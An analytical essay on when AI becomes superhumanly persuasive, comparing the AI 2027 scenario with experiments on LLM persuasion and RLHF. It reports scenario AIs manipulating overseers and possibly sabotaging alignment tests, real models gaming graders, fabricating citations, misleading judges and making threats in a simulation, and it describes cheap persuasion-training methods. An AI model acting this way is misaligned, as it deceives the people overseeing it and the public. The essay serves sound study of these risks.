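In the slowdown ending, people worry about superhuman persuasion before any AI has it. In a box dated November 2027, AI 2027 describes how somebody who controlled a superintelligence might take over by political means. The AI could tell its owner which alliances to form, design the perfect campaign and cut deals that each gave the owner a slight edge. It could also give the owner's rivals deliberately bad advice. The country might stay a democracy in name only, because the AIs would rig its elections or sway voters so skilfully that rigging was unnecessary. The Oversight Committee lets all its members read the logs of each other's conversations with the AIs, to stop them plotting against one another.

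OpenBrain doesn't regain its earlier capability level until January 2028, when Safer-2 roughly matches the October version of Agent-4. Safer-3 follows in February and is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. It could potentially beat the CIA at mass influence campaigns, but it meets the bar for organisations only in theory, because nobody in the story gives it a nation-state's resources and lets it run such a campaign.

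Safer-3 is also "superhuman at offering advice", partly because it can do so much work. Its 400,000 copies think at 75 times human speed and keep research reports ready on the hundred questions a user is most likely to ask. If the user asks something else, they write a new report a hundred times faster than the best human analysts could.

OpenBrain's chief executive consults Safer-3 on most of his decisions, and the President asks it about geopolitics. When asked for a plan, it leaves the decision to them and lays out three options: do nothing and fall behind China, race to crush China, or make a deal. According to Safer-3, more room to proceed cautiously could reduce the risk of losing control of its successors. The President chooses to race anyway. Safer-3 seems to be trying only to inform him, whereas Agent-5 would probably have steered him.

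In March, as the presidential primaries begin, Safer-3 "has the capacity to be the world's greatest campaign advisor". The committee's members support different candidates and can read each other's logs, so none of them can get Safer-3's help in secret. They agree to give both major parties the same access.

Safer-4 follows in April. AI 2027 describes it as a superintelligence, vastly smarter than the top humans in every domain, and one of the two examples given is that it is "much better than Bismarck at politics". In May a smaller version goes out to the public, with undisclosed instructions to improve public sentiment around AI. This is the first time in either ending that anyone deliberately uses a superhuman AI to change public opinion.

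It is hard to tell whether the AI's persuasion works, because the story doesn't separate its effect from the effect of good news. OpenBrain's net approval is about −20 per cent in March, and by July Americans feel optimistic for the first time in years. But by then both parties have promised a basic income to people who lose their jobs, and America and China have agreed a peace treaty.

By June the Chinese AIs are "superhuman at everything, including persuasion", and have given their government a great deal of evidence that it can trust them. America and China hold a summit that month. Some American delegates wear earpieces for Safer-4's advice, and the Chinese delegates have laptops connected to DeepCent-2, so the AIs on both sides are steering the talks. The Americans tell the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine its weights. The Chinese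 suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then offer a set of tests designed by Safer-4, which the Chinese run on their own machines, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that it may have sabotaged the tests, but the discussion makes no progress.

The American warning was true, as DeepCent-2 admits to Safer-4 a month later. Safer-4, which far exceeds Bismarck, had helped the Americans argue their case, but they failed because their listeners distrusted them and had a superhuman adviser of their own. On this evidence, Safer-4 can't convince every listener of every claim.

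AI 2027 comes closest to that last bar in 2029, with a still more advanced model called Safer-∞. Some people in the story suggest asking it to guide humanity. Others object that it "could so easily persuade humanity of its vision" that an AI would then be determining our destiny. Nobody tests whether it could. In a footnote on decisions governments will face, AI 2027 asks whether people should be allowed to use AI to convert their neighbours to an ideology, or to ensure that their children never lose their faith.

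### The placement in months

The simplest reading takes November 2027 as the date for the race ending, when Agent-5 outdoes any group of humans at office politics, and February 2028 for the slowdown ending. Measured against the milestones, that gives:

| Milestone | Race ending: persuasion superhuman in November 2027 | Slowdown ending: persuasion superhuman in February 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| SC | 8 months after | 11 months after |
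| SAR | 3 months after | 6 months after |
| SIAR | Same month | No date given |
| ASI | 1 month before | 2 months before |

The two endings give different dates, but in both, AI passes the best human persuaders when it is at or just short of the SIAR milestone. Safer-3 speeds up AI research by a factor of 200, and Kokotajlo and Lifland put the SIAR milestone at a factor of 250.

Several of these gaps are uncertain because the text is ambiguous. The scenario's table puts the SAR in August, but the chapter titled "Agent-4, the Superhuman AI Researcher" is set in September. In August, America's AIs already speed up research by a factor of 25, which is Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure for an SAR, while Agent-4 is still "upcoming". The August SAR may have been a late version of Agent-3, or Agent-4 while it was still in training. If the SAR instead arrives in September, superhuman persuasion comes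 two months later rather than three.

There is also a case for dating superhuman persuasion to December, the same month as artificial superintelligence (ASI), if the standard is evidence of skill with people outside the company. In November, Agent-5 has had no explicit training outside AI research, though it can quickly teach itself to exceed top human experts "if given the chance". It is already superior at office politics that month, but AI 2027 makes its claim about lobbying and charisma in December, once Agent-5 has politicians to talk to.

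The AI Futures Project's summary of the scenario could support an earlier date. Its chart adds a milestone between the SAR and the SIAR, a "superhuman remote worker" that speeds up AI research 100 times. The summary doesn't define the term, but if it covers everyone who works from a computer, it includes people who sell and negotiate by email and video call. AI would then be better than they are at selling and negotiating before Agent-5 existed.

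The date of ASI is also uncertain. The table puts it in December 2027, but AI 2027 doesn't describe Agent-5 as "far beyond top human geniuses in every field" until mid-2028. Even then, a footnote allows for a short period in which some humans are still better at some niche skills. If ASI arrives in mid-2028, superhuman persuasion comes about seven months before it. With Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date of April 2028, the gap is five months. A small inconsistency also suggests that the chapter dates aren't exact to the month. In the November chapter, AI 2027 says the committee decided "months ago" that things were probably fine, but OpenBrain and the government only set up the committee in October.

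Superhuman persuasion also comes later in the sequence when measured in calendar months than when measured in research progress. The formula that turns human research time into calendar time also works in reverse. If the multiplier rises exponentially from a to b as the work gets done, then in T calendar years the company makes as much algorithmic progress as humans alone would make in T × ln(b/a) ÷ (1/a − 1/b) years. With the dates in the scenario's table and the multipliers from Kokotajlo and Lifland, this gives about 4 years of human progress between the SC and the SAR, 16 between the SAR and the SIAR, and 50 in the single month between the SIAR and ASI. Agent-5 becomes a superhuman persuader eight months into the nine between the SC and ASI, when only about 20 of the 70 years of research have been done.

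## Does the AI become persuasive as a by-product, or is it trained to persuade?

An AI company could end up with a persuasive model in three ways. General ability might carry over, so that a model built for research is also good with people. Training might reward the model for impressing whoever grades its work, and so unintentionally teach it to win people over. Or the company might deliberately train it to persuade.

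If persuasion comes with general ability, it should arrive once the AI is smart enough, and AI 2027's late date is reasonable. If it takes deliberate training, it arrives when a company decides to do that training, which could be much earlier. AI 2027 attributes persuasion mainly to general ability. Rewards for impressing graders also contribute from 2025 onwards, but nobody in either ending trains an AI to persuade.

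### How Agent-5 learns office politics

OpenBrain has explicitly trained Agent-5 only for AI research. The AI Futures Project attributes Agent-5's political skill to its "superhuman learning abilities and general intelligence", combined with access to the company's messages and emails.

Agent-5 mainly brings an ability to learn to new fields, rather than a finished skill, much as a good linguist picks up a sixth language quickly but still has to study it. It can overtake top experts in other fields "from easily available materials", which for office politics are years of its colleagues' correspondence. Even in mid-2028, according to a footnote by the AI Futures Project, it has practised most professions for no more than a few months. It makes up for this by reading everything, reasoning at length about each decision and learning faster than people do.

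Agent-4 is the main evidence against the idea that political skill transfers fully from other abilities. It is already better than any human at AI research, yet Kokotajlo suggested in his LessWrong reply that it might be poor at corporate politics. Access to data doesn't by itself explain why Agent-5 is better at politics, because Agent-4 also runs the company's cybersecurity and could presumably read much of the same correspondence. The two models differ in design. Agent-4 works out how its own mind operates and rewrites much of it as readable code, and the result, Agent-5, thinks faster and more rationally.

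In the slowdown ending, Safer-3's persuasiveness is more purely a by-product of general ability. Its skills still centre on research and development, especially AI research, but the AI Futures Project expects it to outdo the CIA at influence campaigns. The story never describes it studying propaganda.

The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained raised an objection in an exchange the AI Futures Project reprinted. He expects AIs to beat every public benchmark by 2027 or 2028 but to keep odd weaknesses wherever the important data is private, because the people who hold that data know its value. Much of the data on persuasion is private. Speeches are public, but the best lobbyists work in meetings that nobody transcribes. In AI 2027, Agent-5 gets private data inside OpenBrain by reading everyone's messages. In December it starts talking to senior officials for hours a day, which is presumably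 how it learns about Washington.

### Alexander's fast learners

Scott Alexander argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that we should expect AIs to be good at persuasion. He calls persuasion, or charisma, "a normal, non-magical human skill" that some people have more of than others. He thinks more charismatic people probably have better data efficiency, meaning that they learn good social skills from fewer social interactions. A superintelligent AI could also learn from few interactions, so it could become charismatic in the same way. He attributes the expectation that AIs will invent starships but fail at small talk to 1960s science fiction.

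Alexander says only that charming people are "probably" charming because they learn quickly, and he offers no evidence for it. They may instead have had more practice, since people who enjoy company seek it out. Some of the difference could also be looks, voice or confidence, which an AI might get from a well-designed avatar without learning anything. And people who learn mathematics from very few examples aren't noticeably more charming, which suggests that fast learning in one field doesn't guarantee it in another. Still, the conclusion could be true even if he is wrong about humans, because an AI that learned any subject faster than people do would also learn charm faster.

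OpenBrain would have enough computing power to teach Agent-4 social skills. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project estimates that a 30-year-old's brain has done about 10²⁴ calculations and that Agent-4 needs about 4,000 times as many to learn the same skills, or 4 × 10²⁷. OpenBrain's chips do 4 × 10²² a second, so if OpenBrain used all of them, Agent-4 could match a 30-year-old's learning, including social skills, in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. But the estimate covers only calculations, and Agent-4 would also need a source of conversations to learn from.

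An AI that learns slowly from each conversation could compensate by having more of them. A politician who has 20 conversations a day for 40 years will have had about 290,000, and Agent-5's 400,000 copies could pass that with one conversation each. In November, though, the people who matter most to Agent-5 are the ten members of the Oversight Committee. It can't practise on them freely, because one clumsy lie might get it shut down. Learning from few interactions is most useful in this situation, and Alexander's argument fits it well.

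Training data may also be scarce for the very best human performance. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander lists this among the reasons AI might take longer than expected, since it could make improving at the top of the human range much harder than improving at the bottom. He was writing about AI in general, but persuaders as skilled as Bismarck are also rare.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander says one reason he expects superintelligences to get government support for building a robot economy is that "persuasion and politics are trainable skills". This is consistent with Agent-5's political skill being a by-product, because a skill is trainable if practice improves it, whether or not a company organises the practice. People train themselves to play chess, and Agent-5 does something similar with office politics.

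The remark conflicts with the idea that political skill carries over without any further learning. But it applies only to AIs that are already "better than humans at all trainable skills", which is close to the definition of ASI, so we can't infer from it how early an AI might learn to persuade. If anything, it suggests that a company could choose to teach persuasion sooner.

### What the graders reward

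OpenBrain's models get practice at impressing people long before Agent-5. The AI Futures Project gives an example from today's chatbots. During training, human raters gave higher marks to claims with citations, so the models learned to cite sources and made them up when none existed. Researchers who examined and altered models' internal activity found that in some cases the models knew the citations were fake.

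Agent-3's training goes further in this direction. A thousand copies get a few hundred chips, an internet connection and a research problem, and are scored on the result: "the more impressive it is, the higher your score". The training therefore strengthens whatever behaviour impresses the judge. OpenBrain can tell honest answers from dishonest ones on well-defined machine learning tasks and reward them accordingly, but on other subjects it can only reward answers that seem honest. The AI Futures Project speculates that such training could teach a model to pursue generally useful aims, including "impressing and flattering various humans", at first to be a better assistant and eventually for their own sake.

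There was some evidence for this when the scenario came out. OpenAI had caught its models cheating the grading system in a training run, partly because they wrote "let's hack" in their reasoning. Anthropic had got a model to take actions it believed its grader favoured, although the grader wasn't rewarding them. The Anthropic result is closer to a social skill, because the model was acting on a belief about someone else's tastes, whereas breaking a grading program takes no understanding of people.

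Even so, grading teaches a narrow kind of persuasion. The model learns to convince a reader that its work is good, and that reader is usually short of time and already hopes it is. Flattery and persuasion both require some knowledge of what people like to hear, but a flatterer can have plenty of that knowledge and still not change anyone's mind.

The audience also changes, because by September 2027 copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 do most of the grading. The AI Futures Project lists "impressing various automated evaluation systems" among the things Agent-4 did a lot of in training. Agent-4 is therefore very good at looking good to Agent-3, but it does badly against the human experts who cross-examine it in the slowdown ending. We should expect roughly this pattern if models learn to persuade whoever grades them, and it is a reason to doubt that grading alone would produce a great persuader of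 humans. Agent-5's talent for giving the committee exactly the evidence it wants looks like the same habit at a much higher level, though the scenario doesn't make that connection.

### Hacking came without special training

Hacking is a clearer example in AI 2027 of a skill that comes as a by-product. The training that teaches Agent-1 to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker in late 2025. By February 2027, Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and thousands of copies can work at once. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander expects AI to scare people with hacking before it scares them with bioterrorism, partly because AIs were already improving fast at coding and partly because hackers don't need lab supplies.

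Something similar happened in April 2026, ten months before officials in the story take an interest in Agent-2's hacking. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as its most capable model. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. FutureSearch sets the scenario's sentence about Agent-1 beside a statement by Anthropic's security testers that these abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, states that Anthropic didn't train the model on security tasks.

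Others confirmed this ability. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner exercises. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn separate flaws into parts of an attack and then combine those parts into a complete attack.

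Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. That match is some evidence for the by-product theory, because if hacking comes with general ability, several companies should get it at around the same time. It isn't proof, since OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.5 on security tasks.

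Hacking also arrived early, while Lifland and Kokotajlo graded overall AI progress as slower than the scenario. Capabilities that emerge as by-products may not arrive in the scenario's order, so persuasion could also come early.

There are two reasons to think persuasion is less likely than hacking to emerge as a by-product. First, hacking relies largely on coding skill. Someone who understands a program well enough to write it has most of the knowledge needed to find its flaws, but a model can't learn from a codebase when to stop pressing a nervous senator. Second, a model can find out within seconds whether an attack got into the computer, then try again. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* illustrates how much this feedback helps. It tentatively estimates that by March 2026 public models could succeed about half the time at easily checked software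 tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. Its supporting examples include some hacking results.

Mythos Preview showed a hint of more social behavior in one of Anthropic's internal tests, which simulated a business. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) recounts that the model turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off supplies to control prices. The test shows that the model could find a strong bargaining position, but because threats aren't persuasion, it doesn't show that the model could persuade anyone.

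### What it takes to score a conversation

The scenario's treatment of research suggests that persuasion should lag behind coding. In January 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at building and running experiments, but it is better than only a quarter of OpenBrain's scientists at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments. The AI Futures Project says research taste is hard to train because feedback takes longer and there is less data. Agent-3 is also worse at alignment research, the work of giving AIs the goals their makers intend, than at making AIs more capable. The AI Futures Project says this is partly because OpenBrain has hardly trained it for alignment research and partly because the subject is inherently harder to train.

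Both reasons apply to persuasion. OpenBrain builds special training tasks for research taste from March 2027 and gets a superhuman AI researcher about five months later. It builds no such tasks for persuasion, which becomes superhuman eight months after March. This explanation for persuasion's late arrival fits the scenario, though AI 2027 doesn't give it.

Researchers can score persuasion by asking people what they think before and after a conversation, but detecting a small effect takes many people. If a message moves people by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and their answers typically differ from the average by 25, a researcher who surveyed each person once would need about 2,450 people who had read the message and as many who hadn't to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect by the usual standard. By contrast, a program can check a coding model's work in seconds. Reinforcement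 learning can cope with noisy scores by averaging over many attempts, so developers wouldn't have to test every message this thoroughly, but they would still need a lot of listeners.

Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the feedback problem could be "a huge conceptual blocker" for research, because ground truth, a reliable record of which answers were right, is hard to get for research tasks. They also point out that some coding tasks, such as writing code that faithfully captures what a scientist intended, have the same problem, and that a superhuman coder would already have mastered those. They give a 30 per cent chance that getting from superhuman coding to superhuman research is a scientific problem rather than a matter of building better training tasks, in which case they think it would take humans about 2 to 15 years.

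At its September pace of 50 times normal, OpenBrain could get through five years of research in about five weeks. Persuasion research would still have a bottleneck, though, because the listeners are human. OpenBrain would have to wait a month to find out whether people still hold their new opinion a month later.

AI judges could replace the humans. By March 2027 in the story, models can judge subjective things like the quality of a piece of work well enough to train other models. A company could have one model argue and another play the voter, thousands of times an hour. But the first model might learn what convinces the second rather than what convinces people, just as Agent-4 learned what convinced Agent-3, so the company would need to test it on real people occasionally.

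Some persuasion also has results that are easy to measure, such as whether a sale goes through or how much money a fundraising letter raises. Advice to a president on China is much harder to score, because years may pass before anyone knows whether it was good, let alone whether it was what changed his mind. Based on feedback alone, we would therefore expect AIs to become superhuman at sales well before they become superhuman at political persuasion. AI 2027 mostly shows its AIs doing work closer to political persuasion.

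### Who could have trained a persuader

The closest anyone in AI 2027 comes to deliberately training an AI to persuade is in May 2028, when OpenBrain secretly instructs the public version of Safer-4 to improve sentiment around AI. But the instruction only directs how Safer-4 uses its abilities, and by then it is already far better than Bismarck at politics.

The other candidates for persuasion training are weaker still. OpenBrain trains some copies of Agent-5 to keep government secrets, which is a social skill of a sort but mostly involves withholding information. Agent-4's graders check that it gives acceptable answers on politics and moral dilemmas, which teaches it not to offend. An early footnote mentions a training course in using Slack.

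OpenBrain has little reason to do more, because it wants AIs that speed up AI research and believes, correctly in the story, that everything else will follow. Other companies have different priorities. In late 2026 OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1 and is easier to fine-tune, or train further for a particular purpose. By July 2027 several credible startups are trying to automate almost every white-collar profession, presumably including sales.

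In AI 2027, companies can buy what they need to train a persuasive model a year before Agent-5 exists and months before the superhuman coder. A fundraising company could fine-tune Agent-1-mini on its records of which letters brought in money, then keep training it on the results of new ones. The scenario doesn't show anyone trying this, and the resulting model might be only as good as the company's best letter-writer, or excellent at raising money for one cause and useless at anything else.

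## What do experiments show about where persuasive skill comes from?

Nobody in AI 2027 trains an ordinary model to persuade, but several real research teams have. Others have compared models of very different sizes or tested whether ordinary training teaches models to persuade their graders.

The comparisons between models of different sizes help show whether persuasive skill comes with general ability. The training experiments help show how easily a developer could produce that skill early, on purpose or by accident.

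### Bigger models, single messages

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) reports a spring 2024 experiment in which 24 models wrote 720 short messages on ten American political issues. The researchers surveyed 25,982 American adults, some of whom read one of these messages before saying how much they agreed with its position. They gave all the open models the same basic training in following instructions, so the models differed mainly in size, and they trained none of them to persuade.

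A model of average size, with about 38 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), moved readers by 5.8 percentage points. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of size, so a model ten times as large moved readers about 2.9 points more. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds as much as going from 70 to 700 billion, which is why the team describes the returns as sharply diminishing. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the most advanced models in the test, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

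A logarithmic law doesn't set a ceiling on persuasiveness by itself, because companies can keep multiplying the size of their models. The reason larger models did better is stronger evidence for a ceiling. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Once they adjusted for these scores, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness. Neither message length nor emotional language reliably predicted it. Many of the small models were unpersuasive because they wrote badly or strayed off topic, and the best models already had perfect scores.

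So general ability helped up to the point where a model could write a competent short argument, which the leading models could already do in 2024. But a message of about 200 words gives a very capable persuader little chance to show that skill, because the writer can't answer an objection or drop an argument that isn't working.

### Conversations with 77,000 people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to chat with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The team measured persuasion by comparing their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

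GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 each shifted people's views by about 3 points more in a chat than with a 200-word message. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The study's main purpose was to compare different ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Added persuasion (points) | Effect before the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in pretraining | 1.59 | 10.6 |
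| OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o, compared with its older one | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion reward model, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| The same method, companies' finished models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open models | 0.26 (could be zero) | 7.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.43 | 8.5 |

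The best evidence that persuasive skill comes with general ability is from the open models, which all received the same training for conversation and none for persuasion. Among these, ten times the computing power added 1.83 points to persuasion, slightly more than the 1.59 points across all models.

The gain is slow, however. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.59 points, so doubling the leading models' 10.6-point effect would take nearly five million times as much. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, but there is no sign of a sudden jump in the trend. Among the companies' finished models, the team found no reliable relationship between size and persuasion.

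The largest single difference was between two versions of GPT-4o that are thought to be the same size. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. On the study's fitted line, a company would need about 160 times the computing power to get the same improvement from scale.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that post-training is likely to matter more than scale for the persuasiveness of near-future AI. This is compatible with the by-product view, because post-training can also make a model more capable in general. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed in GPT-4o. OpenAI may have improved the model's reasoning, rewarded answers that users liked, or made some other change that happened to help. The AIs in AI 2027 also get much of their research skill from post-training, which could make them more persuasive without anyone intending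 it.

### A small model with a large coach

The levers study also tested two methods of training models specifically to persuade. In the first, the team fine-tuned open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier stage. This made the models slightly more persuasive at most, and the difference could easily have been chance.

For the second method, the team used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a separate AI that predicted how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the listener saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points for the open models, more than they would gain from ten times the computing power. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to 9 and matched the older GPT-4o.

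In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), a press release about the work, Hackenburg says that fine-tuning can make very small models "as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim. Fine-tuning the open models themselves achieved almost nothing. The improvement came from using a reward model to choose among their replies, and that reward model was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, itself a large proprietary model. The experiment does not show whether a small reward model would choose as well.

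The study still shows that deliberate training can be cheap. The team needed tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants and access to OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, both of which a political consultancy could afford. It didn't need to build a new model or discover anything about how AIs learn.

The same method did much less for models that companies had already trained extensively, adding only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies are more alike, so the reward model has less to choose from. They also think their method understates what is possible, because it compared only replies written under the same instructions. Even so, persuasion training with 2025 methods did more to help weak models catch up than to improve the best ones. This weakens the case that a developer could reach superhuman persuasion early just by adding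 a training stage.

The team also estimated that an AI combining the most effective model, prompt, training and personalisation would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average set-up in the study. People who disagreed at the start would move by 26.1 points rather than 15.2. A determined actor could therefore get considerably more persuasion out of existing models, although a good part of the increase would come from choosing the right model and prompt.

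### Persuasion by weight of facts

The models in the levers study persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The team randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies, including storytelling and moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's values). Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Moral reframing did worse than the plain instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which campaigners encourage people to talk about their own experiences.

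Personalisation, which many people feared after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, made little difference. The team tried putting the listener's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, fine-tuning on personal data, and giving the reward model the same data. None of these increased persuasion by more than a point.

Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across the experiment's conditions, and 75 per cent among the companies' own models. When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation on average, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The reward model also increased the number of claims, and it increased persuasion most where it added the most claims.

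These figures don't prove that the claims themselves persuade people, because the team randomised the instructions and the models, not the number of claims. An instruction that produces more facts might also produce better-organised arguments. But the pattern has held up with newer models. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, given only a prompt, beat expert human persuaders. The number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across the groups of humans and AIs.

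This is good evidence for the by-product view. Companies have reasons unrelated to persuasion for wanting models that know many facts and write quickly. If those abilities make a model persuasive in conversation, any company that builds a good research assistant will also get a fairly good debater.

Arguing well in these experiments is a different skill from the charm Agent-5 uses to win officials over during months of conversation. The volunteers spent a few minutes with a stranger, usually on a subject where they had little at stake. The results are much better evidence of how an AI learns to argue than of how it would learn to become a president's most trusted friend.

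### The cost in accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Across the levers study, fact-checking rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent when it was told to use information and 78 per cent when it was given other instructions. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o made it much more persuasive but reduced the share of accurate claims by about 12.5 percentage points. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. In the combined set-up, 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the study's average of 16 per cent.

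Lying doesn't seem to have made the models persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one large open model to make up information. It made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. More likely, the persuasive models made inaccurate claims because a model asked for two dozen facts in nine minutes runs out of good ones and keeps going.

Fine-tuning on successful conversations instead raised accuracy by about 5 points but didn't reliably increase persuasion. So persuasion training doesn't have to make a model less truthful. The problem arises when training rewards changing people's minds without checking the facts. OpenBrain has a similar problem with Agent-3, because on many subjects it can only reward answers that seem honest.

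### Later attempts to train persuaders

A newer experiment conflicts with the levers study on which kind of training works. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained one 8-billion-parameter model in three stages and measured its persuasiveness after each. The first stage used conspiracy websites, and the second used arguments from an earlier Anthropic experiment. The third used pairs of arguments for the same claim to train the model to favor the one that had persuaded readers more.

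The team then had 835 Americans read texts on ten questions, such as whether to keep the penny or enlarge the Supreme Court. The second stage increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the first, a small to moderate effect. The third added 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the levers study, by contrast, imitating good examples hardly helped, but using a model trained to distinguish better replies from worse ones did help.

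The two results may be compatible. Dalmiere and colleagues started with a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites, which probably didn't make it good at arguing about pennies, so it had more to gain from good examples. They also chose their training settings by having another AI judge whether the model's output was coherent, which selects for competent writing rather than the most persuasive writing.

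Their result for GPT-4 is a reason for caution about the experiment. GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones, even though single messages from AI models moved readers by several points in Hackenburg's studies. Either these texts were unusually weak or the experiment was poor at detecting persuasion. The experiment does support the idea that a small team can train a small model to be more persuasive, but it can't show how much such training would improve a leading model, because the team didn't try it on one.

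Both studies relied on records of real people changing their minds, which are expensive to collect. Dalmiere and colleagues describe a cheaper source of data that Singh and colleagues used in 2024. From 180 million promotional tweets, Singh's team found 1.57 million pairs in which the same author said nearly the same thing at about the same time but got very different numbers of likes. An AI explained why the more popular tweet did better, and a small model trained on those explanations outperformed GPT-4 at making text more persuasive. Likes are plentiful but only a rough measure of persuasion, since people can like a tweet without changing their minds.

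Other researchers have replaced the human audience with a simulated one so that they can use reinforcement learning. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng et al. (2026) trained a system to choose among 27 persuasive strategies during a ten-turn conversation. The system can use a running estimate of the listener's personality to decide, for example, whether to appeal to logic or to somebody's credibility.

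A model rewarded only at the end of a long conversation can't easily learn which of its remarks helped persuade the listener and which hurt its case. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*. They simulate a listener whose internal state can move towards or away from the persuader's position, and their training method uses that state to give rewards during the conversation.

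Simulated listeners could give persuasion training the quick feedback that coding already has, but only if they behave like people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that the usual method, telling a language model to play the listener, fails to reproduce how people's beliefs change during a conversation. Listeners simulated this way scored 64 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for a human reference. A simulation that kept a record of the listener's beliefs and updated it after each message scored 81.

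So the simulation problem may be solvable, although a model could learn tricks that work only on the simulated listener. A gain in simulation alone is weak evidence of how soon AI could persuade the public.

Real conversations therefore remain valuable. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example transcripts from their 2026 study. They withheld the rest partly to protect personal data and partly because transcripts that record how much each listener's opinion changed could help someone train a persuasive model.

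### Training for approval

In the experiments so far, people wanted a persuasive model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether ordinary training can produce one by accident. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns which answers people approve of, and training then makes the main model produce more answers like those.

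The team trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. For the stories, it tried two reward models, one made for the task and one based on people's general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, it used a simple automatic test designed to imitate a human checker. It then paid people with relevant experience to judge whether the answers were right, giving them three minutes per story question and ten per program.

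After training, people approved of more answers, but the answers were hardly more likely to be right:

| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

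The trained models made up more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. In programming, they wrote faulty code that was harder to read but still passed the few tests the judges wrote. At first this seemed to show clearly that models can learn to convince their graders without anyone meaning to teach them to.

It now looks much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and published their findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the machine learning conference ICLR. The training program had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could only score arguments on whether they sounded good. When the researchers reran the original set-up, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent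 of the time.

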